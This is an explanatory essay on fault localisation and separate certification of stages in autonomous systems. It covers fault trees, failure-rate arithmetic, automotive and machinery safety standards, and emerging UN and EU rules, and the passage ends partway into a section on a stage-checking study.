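# Fault localisation in multi-stage autonomous systems and the independence of separately certified stages

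## Stages, faults and certificates

A multi-stage autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without step-by-step human direction and passes information through several parts in turn. Examples include self-driving cars, industrial robots and agents built on language models. A stage is a part that takes the output of earlier parts and passes its own output on. Engineers also call stages modules, components or elements. Fault localisation is the search for the stage, step or piece of code responsible when such a system goes wrong. Separate certification takes place before anything has gone wrong, when a developer or assessor tests one stage alone and documents that it meets its requirements. Both practices assume that people can judge a stage apart from its neighbours.

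*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the assembled car, drone or robot behaves correctly. It lists combining evidence from separate parts as an open research problem.

### Three pipelines

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual stages of an automated driving system. Perception detects the position, size and velocity of other road users from sensor data. Prediction estimates the path each of them is likely to take. Planning chooses the car's own path, and control turns that path into low-level commands to the vehicle. Another component estimates the car's own location. The stages exchange many messages. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, each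 component usually runs at least ten times a second, some run a hundred times a second, and a single planning message can hold more than a thousand numbers.

A factory robot carries parts to a dock across a floor where people walk. Its sensors detect what is nearby, its safety logic determines whether it may proceed or must slow down or stop, and its motion stage drives the wheels. In an industrial plant, engineers either put the safety functions in a separate protection system or build them into the plant's own control, according to part 10 of the car-safety standard ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018). *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) includes a simulated warehouse robot with a similar task. The robot has 90 seconds to travel 12 metres and stop within 10 centimetres of its dock, without exceeding half a metre per second. A worker crosses its route, timed so that the two will meet if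 the robot never yields. Perception, localisation and drive stay fixed in the study, while different suppliers could provide the local controller.

The third pipeline belongs to a household robot run by a language model, whose owner asks it to turn on the microwave. The model has to work out what the request means (understanding), connect the words to the particular appliance in front of the camera (grounding) and produce the movements (action). For an agent that operates a computer, grounding means finding the right button on the screen. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark of household hazards, cuts the same process slightly differently, into task understanding, environment perception, high-level planning and low-level action, and writes it as a chain of functions:

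$$\alpha = \Phi_A(\Phi_P(\Phi_T(u), \Phi_E(i)), i)$$

Here *u* is the instruction, *i* the camera image and α the sequence of actions. Φ_T extracts the goal from the instruction, and Φ_E extracts the state of the room from the image. Φ_P makes a plan from the two, and Φ_A turns the plan into actions. The image is used in both perception and the action stage, so the stages do not form a strict sequence. One of the benchmark's cases is a microwave with a cat inside. A robot could interpret the request correctly and press the correct button, and the result would still be terrible because the danger was in the room. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly notes that a physical agent's planner can propose a valid plan that the controller cannot execute, and that a robot can execute accurately in pursuit of an invalid goal.

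### Faults, errors and failures

A mechanic has refitted the car's front camera two degrees out of alignment, so objects 30 metres ahead appear about a metre to one side of where they are. When a woman steps onto a crossing at that distance, perception places her on the pavement. Prediction, planning and control all work properly on that information, and the car drives over the crossing without slowing.

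The crooked camera is the fault, the wrong position in the car's memory is the error, and driving on is the failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The cause is "adjudged" because somebody has to settle on one. An investigator might stop at the camera, or go on to the garage that had no calibration routine.

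Many errors never become failures. On an empty road, the same camera misplaces lamp posts by a metre without consequence. A backup may absorb an error, or a fresh measurement may overwrite the bad value before any stage uses it. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on the level of analysis. A wrong output from perception is a failure of the perception stage, an external fault for the prediction stage that receives it, and a fault in one component when the whole car is analysed.

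Other standards put error and fault in a different order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software engineering vocabulary in which the error comes before the fault, since an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the form that mistake takes in the software.

Now suppose the camera is straight, but the woman is carrying a large flat parcel that hides most of her body. Every component works as built, yet the detector reports no pedestrian. ISO (2022) covers such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, and calls the weakness a functional insufficiency. It may be a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's short range, or a gap in the specification. For example, the system cannot process an uncommon road sign properly if the requirements omit it. The circumstance that exposes the weakness, here the parcel,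 is the triggering condition. Some insufficiencies lead to dangerous behaviour only in combination with others elsewhere in the system.

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be seen as a kind of design fault, but it treats them separately because the remedies differ. An engineer applying ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and looks for departures from it, while an engineer applying ISO 21448 questions whether that function is safe. Researchers are often less strict about the distinction. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses "fault" and "failure" broadly enough to include a neural network that runs without any defect but gives a wrong answer on unfamiliar input.

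### Certificates, checks and tests

A stage certificate is a documented claim, backed by tests or analysis, that one stage meets its requirements under stated assumptions. For example, a hypothetical supplier of perception software could claim that in daylight, with the camera mounted to within half a degree, the software locates any pedestrian within 40 metres to the nearest 30 centimetres at 9,999 out of 10,000 crossings. The assumptions matter as much as the accuracy figures. If a car's camera is two degrees out, the certificate is still true but does not apply to that car.

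The car industry's closest equivalent is the "safety element out of context". ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical products, defines it as a safety-related element that its makers develop based on assumptions about how it will be used, rather than for a particular context. According to Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*, the firm that later builds the element into a vehicle must confirm that the developer's assumptions match the target system and that the element's specification matches the vehicle's requirements, then verify the element and run integration tests on the target.

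Researchers often express the same idea as an assume-guarantee contract, a promise that a part will deliver a stated property whenever its inputs satisfy a stated assumption. For a stage that contains a learned model, Zheng and colleagues propose that engineers write down assumptions about sensor quality, environmental conditions, delays and the drift of inputs away from the training data. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) builds the safety argument for a whole system from modules, one for each contract.

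To gather evidence for a certificate, engineers need a stage check, a rule for deciding whether one stage's output was acceptable given its input. On a test track they can compare perception's output with the woman's measured position, but on a public road nobody has her true position, so they compare outputs with one another. Antonante and colleagues use diagnostic tests of this kind. If a camera-based detector and a laser-based detector disagree about an obstacle, for example, at least one of them is wrong. They test outputs because an engineer can rarely observe directly that a module is failing.

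In the case of the crooked camera, planning passes its check because it is judged only on what it did "given its input". It received a picture of an empty crossing, and driving on was an acceptable plan for an empty crossing.

An end-to-end test judges only the behaviour of the whole system. Wan and colleagues give a compact example, a rule about safe distance:

$$\forall t \; \forall O, \quad dist(bbox(A,t), bbox(O,t)) \geq c$$

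At every moment *t*, the box drawn around the car *A* must stay at least a distance *c* from the box drawn around every other object *O*. The rule covers nothing inside the car, so a collision violates it whichever stage was at fault, and a car with a faulty stage can still pass by luck. For example, if a pedestrian sees the car coming and waits on the kerb, the car can pass even though its camera is crooked.

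### Why engineers divide systems

The most obvious reason to certify stages separately is the amount of testing the whole system would need. Antonante and colleagues cite an estimate that a developer would need billions of miles to show from mileage alone that a self-driving car crashes less often than a human driver, and would have to start again after every software update. If separate certificates hold, a developer who updates the prediction stage needs new evidence only for that stage.

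The second attraction of separate certification is reuse. In 2001 regulators certified airplanes only as a whole and had no established basis for approving software separately from the aircraft. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) described what separate approval would save. The supplier of an engine controller could develop its safety argument once and contribute it to every aircraft that used the controller. A manufacturer with several competing suppliers would need only a new integration argument for each. Rushby noted that these benefits depend on the integration argument costing less than an argument about the whole aircraft and being no less safe.

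Dividing a system also makes clear who is responsible for each part. Carmakers often build a system together with suppliers, and ISO 26262 requires them to record who does what in a development interface agreement. Wan and colleagues want each bug to go directly to the developer of the responsible component, so that the developer need not study how all the other components interact. Antonante and colleagues distinguish detecting a fault from identifying the faulty part. They give three reasons for identifying it: different faults call for different responses, designers can focus on the weakest component, and regulators can trace responsibility after an accident.

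### The inference from parts to whole

Rushby described the ambition as certifying the whole by somehow combining the properties of one part with those of the rest, each considered in isolation. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for language-model agents. Their architecture has three independently certified layers, and engineers calculate a bound on the safety of the whole agent from the layers' probabilities. Reasoning of this kind rests on four premises.

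- Premise 1: Each stage has a definable correct output for each input.
- Premise 2: The inputs in a stage's tests represent the inputs it meets in the assembled system.
- Premise 3: Failures of different stages are independent, or their dependence is bounded.
- Premise 4: Every system failure includes a failure of some stage.

Premise 1 makes stage checks possible. A stage may have several acceptable outputs, such as different paths past a parked van, but engineers must be able to tell them from the unacceptable ones at that stage. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* requires the properties in a certificate to have a meaning at the boundary of the part, where someone can evaluate them, and also in combination, so that they add up to properties of the system.

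Premise 2 is that each stage's test inputs resemble the inputs it will receive on the road. For perception, the test images must resemble what the car's cameras will record. Planning receives messages from prediction instead of images, so its test inputs must resemble the messages that prediction sends in practice, including their usual inaccuracies.

Premise 3 concerns the statistical independence of failures in different stages. If failures are independent, a failure of perception makes a failure of braking control neither more nor less likely. Failures can be dependent in more than one way. The vocabulary volume of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) distinguishes failures with a common cause from failures that cascade from one element to the next.

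Premise 4 rules out accidents in which the car hits the woman even though perception, prediction, planning and control each produced an acceptable output for the input it received.

It is supposed to follow that engineers can compute the system's safety from the certificates and can trace any system failure to a stage.

For the computation, let $p_i$ be the certified probability that stage *i* fails its check at one crossing. Without premise 1 the number has no meaning, and without premise 2 it describes the test bench only. Premise 4 ensures that the system never fails unless some stage does, so

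$$P(\text{system failure}) \leq P(\text{at least one stage fails}) \leq p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

If each of four stages fails at one crossing in 10,000, the car fails at no more than 4 in 10,000. The argument so far does not use premise 3, because the sum is an upper limit however the failures are related. If the failures were fully independent, the chance that some stage fails would be 3.9994 in 10,000, only slightly below that limit.

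Premise 3 is needed when one part backs up another. Suppose a camera-based and a laser-based detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car overlooks a pedestrian only if both detectors do. The car then overlooks one pedestrian in a million if the misses are independent, but one in 1,000 if the detectors always miss the same people. Safety engineers organise such calculations in diagrams called fault trees, which contain both sums and products, so the general form of the first conclusion needs all four premises.

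Tracing a failure to a stage requires only premises 1 and 4. Premise 1 supplies a check for every stage, and premise 4 guarantees that at least one stage in the failed run will fail its check. Premise 2 is unnecessary because the investigator examines the inputs that actually occurred and doesn't need representative ones. Premise 3 affects how often the search identifies a single stage. If four stages fail independently, each at one crossing in 10,000, then only about one in 6,700 of the crossings with any failure involves two or more failed stages. If failures tend to occur together, the investigator will more often find several failed stages. Even when only one stage fails its check, it may not have caused the bad outcome, since the run might have ended badly anyway. To find out, the investigator can replace that stage's output with the correct one, run the scene again and see whether the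 car stops.

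## Fault trees and the certification of separate parts

A fault tree is a diagram of how failures of a system's parts can combine to make the whole system fail. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and it later spread to nuclear power, aviation and cars. Engineers use it to calculate how likely the system is to fail from how likely its parts are to fail.

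### Building a tree

For example, a robot arm might weld brackets on an open factory floor while a laser scanner sweeps the area around it. When somebody enters that area, the scanner signals a safety controller, the controller orders a stop, and the drive cuts power to the motors.

An engineer starts the tree from the outcome she wants to prevent, called the top event. In this cell, it is an arm that keeps moving with a person beside it. She asks what could directly cause it, asks the same about each answer, and stops at failures for which she has data, called basic events. This cell has three: the scanner fails to report the person, the controller fails to order the stop, or the drive fails to cut the power.

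Gates join the events. Under an OR gate any one event is enough, and under an AND gate all of them must happen. The three failures sit under an OR gate, because each one defeats the stop. If the factory adds a second scanner that covers the same floor, the two scanner failures go under an AND gate:

```
Arm keeps moving (OR)
├── Neither scanner reports the person (AND)
│     ├── Scanner A fails
│     └── Scanner B fails
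├── Controller fails
└── Drive stop fails
```

A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any member means it is no longer enough. The cell with two scanners has three minimal cut sets: the controller alone, the drive alone, and the two scanners together. Failures of scanner A and the drive would also leave the arm moving, but that set is not minimal because the drive failure is enough by itself. The engineer can find these sets without any numbers, and from the sets with one member she can see which parts would leave a worker unprotected if they alone failed.

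To add numbers, she usually assumes that each part fails at a constant rate λ. The probability that it has failed by time *t* is then

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the failures are independent, the probabilities combine at the gates as

$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n, \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

When the probabilities are small, the OR formula gives almost exactly their sum.

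Good hardware fails so rarely that engineers measure its failure rate in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so the unit makes sense only for large numbers of parts. If 100,000 scanners with a rate of 150 FIT each run for a year, about 131 of them will fail.

### The robot cell under ISO 13849-1

Suppose the single scanner has a dangerous failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the drive stop 5 × 10⁻⁸. "Dangerous" excludes failures that only halt production, such as a scanner that fails and stops the arm. The rates add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 210 FIT, which is one dangerous failure in about 540 years of continuous running.

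ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls on machinery, grades such a function from performance level a, the weakest, to e. The cell falls within level d, which covers rates from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ per hour. It would remain at that level even if the scanner's true rate were double its data-sheet figure.

A function can have a lower level than any of its parts. Three parts that each fail at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour are all within level d, but their combined rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is level c. ISO 13849-1 also caps the function at the level of its weakest part, even if the combined failure rate would allow a higher level, because a level also reflects the quality of the design and software, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

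Adding a second scanner lowers the failure rate of the whole cell from 210 FIT to about 60, nearly all of it from the controller and the drive. Over a year of continuous running, each scanner has a 0.13% chance of failing, and two independent scanners have a chance of about 1.7 in a million of both failing. A rate of 60 FIT is low enough for level e, although a drive stop rated d would keep the function at d. The improvement depends on the scanners not failing from a shared cause, and ISO 13849-1 requires designers of redundant controls to take measures against that.

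Factories apply this arithmetic under ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot that a manufacturer sells, and Part 2 covers the application that an integrator builds around it. The 2011 edition set the default at level d, with a structure in which no single fault defeats the safety function. The 2025 edition specifies the performance of individual safety functions and sets lighter requirements for a separate class of small, slow, weak robots. It also incorporates the earlier guidance on robots that share space with people and adds cybersecurity. The integrator has to assess the risks of the complete application, including the tool and the workpiece, because holding a blade can make an otherwise harmless arm lethal.

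The integrator must also choose the distance at which the scanner triggers a stop. If the arm needs half a second to stop and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 80 centimetres before the arm is still. If a technician set the scanner to react only within 50 centimetres, the arm could hit the person even though the scanner, controller and drive all worked and the 210 FIT figure was still correct.

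### Reading a tree backwards

After an accident, an investigator can use the same tree to rank suspects. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause *C* once the failure *F* has happened:

$$P(C_i \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid C_i)\,P(C_i)}{P(F)}$$

In the cell with one scanner, each basic event always causes the top event, so a cause's probability after the failure is its share of the total rate. The scanner accounts for 150 of the 210 FIT, so it is the most likely cause, at 71%. If the drive then passes a self-test that catches 90% of dangerous drive faults, the investigator divides the drive's probability by ten, because a faulty drive would pass only one time in ten. The investigator then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one.

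| Cause | Rate (FIT) | After the failure | After the drive also passes its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 150 | 71% | 91% |
| Controller | 10 | 5% | 6% |
| Drive stop | 50 | 24% | 3% |

This is a sensible order for inspecting the parts. But the 91% describes a population of similar cells, so it does not establish what happened in this accident.

The ranking can also mislead. Suppose the scanner works perfectly and the real cause was its 50-centimetre setting. The tree has no branch for that setting, so it has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. The percentages must still add up to 100, so when the drive tests clean, the probabilities of a broken scanner and a broken controller rise. The investigator wrongly becomes more and more confident that the scanner is broken.

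### Car parts made for an unknown car

ISO 26262 applies the same arithmetic to cars. Under it, engineers give each safety goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) lists the targets for random hardware failures: below 10 FIT for ASIL D, below 100 FIT for ASIL C, a recommended target of 100 FIT for ASIL B and no target for ASIL A.

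The article uses electric power steering as its example. A chip that feeds current to the steering motor has an overcurrent failure rate of 28 FIT, and that fault could turn the wheels without the driver's command. This chip alone would exceed the whole ASIL D budget, so the design includes a monitor that compares the commanded and measured current and cuts the power if they disagree. If the monitor catches 90% of these faults, 2.8 FIT go undetected. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if the monitor has also failed, which the tree represents with an AND gate.

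The article's general fault tree applies to any pipeline. A block gives a bad output if the block itself or its input is faulty, and its input is faulty if the previous block gave a bad output. For the car with the crooked camera, an engineer could follow these OR gates from the missed stop back through planning and prediction to perception and the camera mount.

Suppliers often make such parts as safety elements out of context, before they know which car will use them. The maker of a steering unit, for instance, assumes a safety goal and an ASIL, a range of supply voltages, and a time within which the rest of the car will react when the unit reports a fault. If the firm installing the unit finds that one of these assumptions does not hold in its vehicle, it has to change the unit, change the vehicle, or show that the difference does not matter.

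This arrangement is hard to apply to a car without a driver. Kölbl and Leue, in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that ISO 26262 lets a safety mechanism rely on the driver to take over. A steering unit that shuts itself down and sounds a warning may be safe in an ordinary car, but a robotaxi has no driver to hear the warning and must keep steering until it reaches the roadside. Kölbl and Leue also object that the standard treats functions such as steering and braking in isolation, although in a self-driving car each may have to back up the other. An integrator who reads "the driver takes over" in the supplier's documents will notice the mismatch, but an assumption that the supplier never thought to write down is much harder to catch.

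### A collision tree for a whole car

Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, extended the method to a complete self-driving car. Their tree has a collision as its top event and 29 basic events, from camera failure to cyberattack. They held the total to 100 FIT, the ASIL B figure for random hardware failures, which they applied "notionally" to hardware and software together. They allocated 46.06 FIT to perception, 18.93 to external causes such as weather, 18.85 to decision-making and 16.16 to motion control. They concluded that perception contributes most to the risk of collision.

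Dai and Kantarci assigned the input rates at random, subject to the 100 FIT limit, rather than taking them from any car, and reported results from repeated runs. The number of boxes in the diagram explains most of the outcome. Eighteen of the basic events can cause a collision on their own, and their rates add up to the 100 FIT. Eight of those 18 (44%) belong to perception, so random assignment would give perception about 44 FIT on average. If the analysts had split "failure to detect existing objects" into separate boxes for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, perception would have had ten boxes out of 20 and about half the risk.

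The figures make more sense as targets, which is how Dai and Kantarci present them. Failure to detect an existing object has a budget of 6.46 FIT, or one such failure in about 155 million hours. From this budget, a developer can see how good detection would have to be to meet the overall limit under this division, but not whether any detector is that good.

The fault tree joins the sensors with an AND gate, so sensor failure causes a collision only if the camera, laser scanner, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensor all fail. At the listed rates, the chance that all five fail independently within 10,000 hours is about one in 10²¹. That figure leaves out shared causes of failure. Weather has its own box elsewhere in the tree, although heavy snow could blind several of those sensors at once.

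### Rates for learned components

Fault trees handle random hardware faults well because hardware fits their assumptions. Manufacturers make thousands of identical chips, the chips wear out or break at unpredictable times, and handbooks record how often. Even for hardware, the paper with the power-steering example urges caution. It notes that failure data vary widely, and it cites evidence that analysts tend to believe events are independent because the diagram shows them as separate. It describes a finished tree as a "structured record of the analyst's best understanding".

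Software does not wear out. A program with a bug fails whenever it receives input that triggers it, so the article excludes such systematic failures from the calculation. ISO 26262 relies on a disciplined development process to prevent them.

A neural network that detects pedestrians fits neither treatment well. Developers can measure how often it misses people, which is more than they can usually do for an unknown bug. But the result is a proportion of the people in a test, and a fault tree needs failures per hour. Under the hypothetical perception certificate of 9,999 successes in 10,000 crossings, a car that meets a pedestrian at five crossings an hour would have one perception failure every 2,000 hours, or 500,000 FIT. On a country route with one such crossing every two hours, the same software would have 50,000 FIT. Both figures are far above any ASIL target, and the tenfold difference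 comes entirely from how often the car meets pedestrians. Both also depend on the pedestrians on the road being as easy to see as those in the test.

### Better trees and other methods

An ordinary fault tree does not account for the order of failures, which can matter in a car. Suppose a car has a main computer, a fallback computer and a switch between them. If the switch breaks before the main computer fails, the car cannot change over to the fallback. If the main computer fails first, the car changes over before the switch breaks, and no harm follows.

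Dynamic fault trees have extra gates for such cases. One gate fires only if its inputs fail in a given order. Another represents a spare that fails less often while idle, and a third represents a shared dependency, such as several functions that all stop when one computer fails. In *Model-Based Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems*, Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2017) built trees of this kind for perception, planning and actuation, with up to about 300 elements. In one design, a simpler safety path checks the main path and takes over if it fails. The system had a 6% chance of failing within 10,000 hours with both paths on one computer and a 1% chance with them on separate processors, although the functional diagram would show two paths in both cases.

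The rates behind those percentages are illustrative, and Ghadhab and colleagues assume that perception and the other functions contain no systematic faults. Their fault trees therefore model computer failures better, but do not cover a detector that works as built and misses a woman behind a parcel.

A Bayesian network is a more flexible diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on other events. An engineer can use it to express that rain makes both the camera and the laser scanner more likely to miss something. Dai and Kantarci converted their tree into such a network and got the same collision probability from both, 0.001 over 10,000 hours. They took this as confirmation that the two models agree. It also means that the conversion added no dependence, because the network inherited the tree's gates and independent basic events. To benefit from the network, an engineer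 has to add the link from rain to both sensors and estimate its strength.

Kölbl and Leue use software to address the problem of missing branches. Engineers describe in a model how each component behaves when it works and when it fails, and the program searches every combination of states for sequences that lead to the hazard. It then draws the fault tree. It can also identify the absence of an event as a cause, for example when an emergency mode never started. The search covers combinations that a person might overlook, but only among the behaviours in the model. Kölbl and Leue do not address the behaviour of neural networks.

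Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that arise from interactions between parts. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops and ask of each command whether harm could follow if it is missing, comes at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, lasts too long, stops too soon, or is given when it is unsafe. In the robot cell, they would consider the restart command. A worker could walk through the scanned area and stand behind the arm, where the scanner cannot detect her. A colleague who finds the area clear could then press restart. No part has failed, so a tree of component failures would not include the accident.

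STPA gives no probability, and its results depend on where the analysts draw the boundary. Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, in *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, describe an application of STPA to a self-driving car's actuators in which the analysts assumed that the planned path was correct. That assumption excludes the interaction between planning and control, which STPA is best suited to analysing. Engineers also combine methods. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, used fault trees with event sequence diagrams to analyse a robotaxi fleet, including its remote operators and maintenance crews as well as the car.

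### Standards for cars that are not broken

A fault tree can also help engineers divide a safety goal into requirements for each stage. Schönemann and colleagues did this for a car that parks itself in a garage. To avoid hitting people, the system must detect objects, must not plan a harmful path and must not make unintended movements. The team then calculated how precise detection has to be. A parking space 2.30 metres wide leaves a 2-metre car 15 centimetres on each side. They split that margin equally, allowing at most 7.5 centimetres of error in the car's own position and 7.5 in the position of a nearby object.

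Requirements like these give each stage something definite to meet. Schönemann and colleagues add that a car can violate a safety goal without any malfunction, so they also consider what became ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies. Developers who follow it look for conditions that expose a weakness in a working design. They sort scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. They deal with known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car drives, and they test widely to find unknown ones. For example, a large parcel that hides a pedestrian would be a known hazard once someone had thought of it or encountered it.

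UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, covers the complete vehicle and requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to cover interactions between parts, maintenance, changes after release and what the developer learns from cars on the road. Assessors independent of the developers then examine it. UL 4600 sets no numerical pass mark, so weak assessors can accept a weak argument. But a developer cannot complete the case just by combining the certificates for each stage. In the example of the woman with the parcel, the developer would have to explain why the car as a whole is safe near people it cannot detect, perhaps because it slows at every crossing.

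### The UN and EU rules

The United Nations has taken the whole-vehicle approach in the first global rules for automated driving systems, which its vehicle standards forum approved on 24 June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that a manufacturer must submit a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system that extends to its suppliers. The rules rest on the assumption that a car's software will not change its driving by learning on the road. Cars must record data that can help determine responsibility after an incident.

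These rules are not yet in force as a binding UN regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted and take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The United States, Canada and China belong to a parallel agreement and must each write the rules into national law.

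The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the trading company Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. If such a system is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system, according to the wording reproduced by Baker McKenzie (2025). A certifier could therefore approve the network that detects people without assessing the arm that has to stop for them. The manufacturer remains responsible for the complete machine.

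It is unclear which components count as "self-evolving". A scanner that keeps learning in the factory clearly counts. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, argues that most components with machine learning probably count too, even if the model stopped learning before sale. On that reading, far more products need an outside assessment.

The content of the rules is also unfinished. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). They must cover risk management, training data, documentation and the reporting of serious incidents,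 among other things (Northern Ireland Department for the Economy, 2026). Until these apply, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the delay with the example of a forklift that uses AI for emergency braking. A worker walks into its path from behind some piled-up boxes, the AI does not detect the worker, and the brake does not engage. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative has any record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and manufacturers to keep the data for a year. But the data are for national authorities checking whether the machine complies, and the provision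 gives the driver no right to see them.

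## What a stage's own tests show about the whole system

A fault tree needs a failure rate for every stage, and if a stage contains a neural network, that rate has to come from the stage's own tests. Premise 2, that test inputs resemble real ones, is easiest to satisfy for perception, because developers can record test images with the cameras the car will use. The messages in test suites for prediction and planning are often much tidier than the ones those stages receive in the car.

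### How developers test perception and planning

A perception suite consists of recorded drives in which annotators have marked the true position of each road user. nuScenes, a widely used collection, has 1,000 scenes, with boxes drawn around the objects for every half second of recording. The detector draws its own boxes, and a program matches them with the annotators' boxes.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual scores for detectors. Average precision rewards a detector for finding objects without reporting ones that aren't there, and mAP is its mean over the object classes. The nuScenes Detection Score gives half its weight to mAP and half to how accurately the detector measures the objects it finds, including their position, size, heading and speed. Neither score accounts for an object's distance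 from the car.

In nuPlan, a standard planning suite, the planner drives a simulated car through scenes from real roads. According to *Shift & Drift* (2026), the score reflects whether the car stays on the road and on the correct side, avoids at-fault collisions, makes progress compared with a human driver, and drives smoothly. No detector runs, because the simulator gives the planner a list of the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians taken from the dataset's labels.

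Test suites for prediction have the same gap, sometimes by design. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, explains that the recordings were processed with a more accurate system than the one on board the car, so that forecasting research could focus on how road users behave rather than on perception noise. That makes sense for research, but a certificate based on such data would describe a car with better perception than the real one. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) replaced the true tracks with the output of a real tracker. In crowded scenes the tracker sometimes confused one road user with another, and the predictions got worse.

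### Two true certificates and an unsafe car

Suppose perception is within its tolerance at 98% of crossings, and the planner is safe at 99.5% of crossings when it receives perfect object positions. Multiplying the two certificates gives 97.5%. But an output within tolerance is still slightly wrong, and suppose the planner is safe in only 95% of cases with inputs of that kind. If *T* stands for "perception is within tolerance", then

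$$P(\text{safe}) \geq P(T)\,P(\text{safe} \mid T) = 0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$$

The planner's certificate states how often it drives safely with perfect inputs, but the formula requires how often it does so given *T*. Multiplying the certified rates implies 25 unsafe crossings in 1,000, but the assembled car could have 69. Perception is out of tolerance at 20 of these. The car may get through some of them by luck, but even if it got through all 20, it would be safe at only 95.1% of crossings. At the other 49, perception was within its certified tolerance and the planner drove unsafely on inputs that nobody had tested it with.

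Small errors in position can produce large errors in estimated speed. Suppose a woman is standing still on the kerb and perception locates her to within 30 centimetres in every frame, but places her 15 centimetres too far left in one frame and 15 centimetres too far right in the next. At ten frames a second, a car that estimates speed from an object's last two positions, as Schreier and colleagues' simulated car did, would register her as running at 3 metres per second. Its planner might then brake for no reason, or predict that she will be out of the way by the time the car arrives.

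Under an assume-guarantee contract, the planner's assumption has to cover everything that perception's guarantee allows. If perception guarantees positions to within 30 centimetres, the planner's developer should test with positions that are wrong by up to 30 centimetres.

Real perception errors can persist for many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker that reported a vehicle ahead for 19 seconds when there was none, and a detector that missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Simulating perception errors by adding new random noise to perfect positions in each frame would almost never produce either error.

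A planner's inputs also depend on its own earlier decisions. A car that brakes late, for example, is then closer to the pedestrian. Closed-loop tests include this effect because the simulator carries out each plan. Open-loop tests take fewer resources but leave it out. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving systems on one benchmark of each kind. The overall open-loop score ranked the systems much as the closed-loop test did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation for the open-loop collision score alone was 0.45, which could easily be due to chance with eight systems. Some systems did well in the open-loop test by driving very cautiously, then lost points in the closed-loop test for being slow or running out of time.

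### MoDitector's check for each stage

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly studied how stage errors relate to crashes. They ran Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate perception, prediction, planning and control stages, in the CARLA driving simulator. CARLA provides the true position of every object, so they could check every stage during every run.

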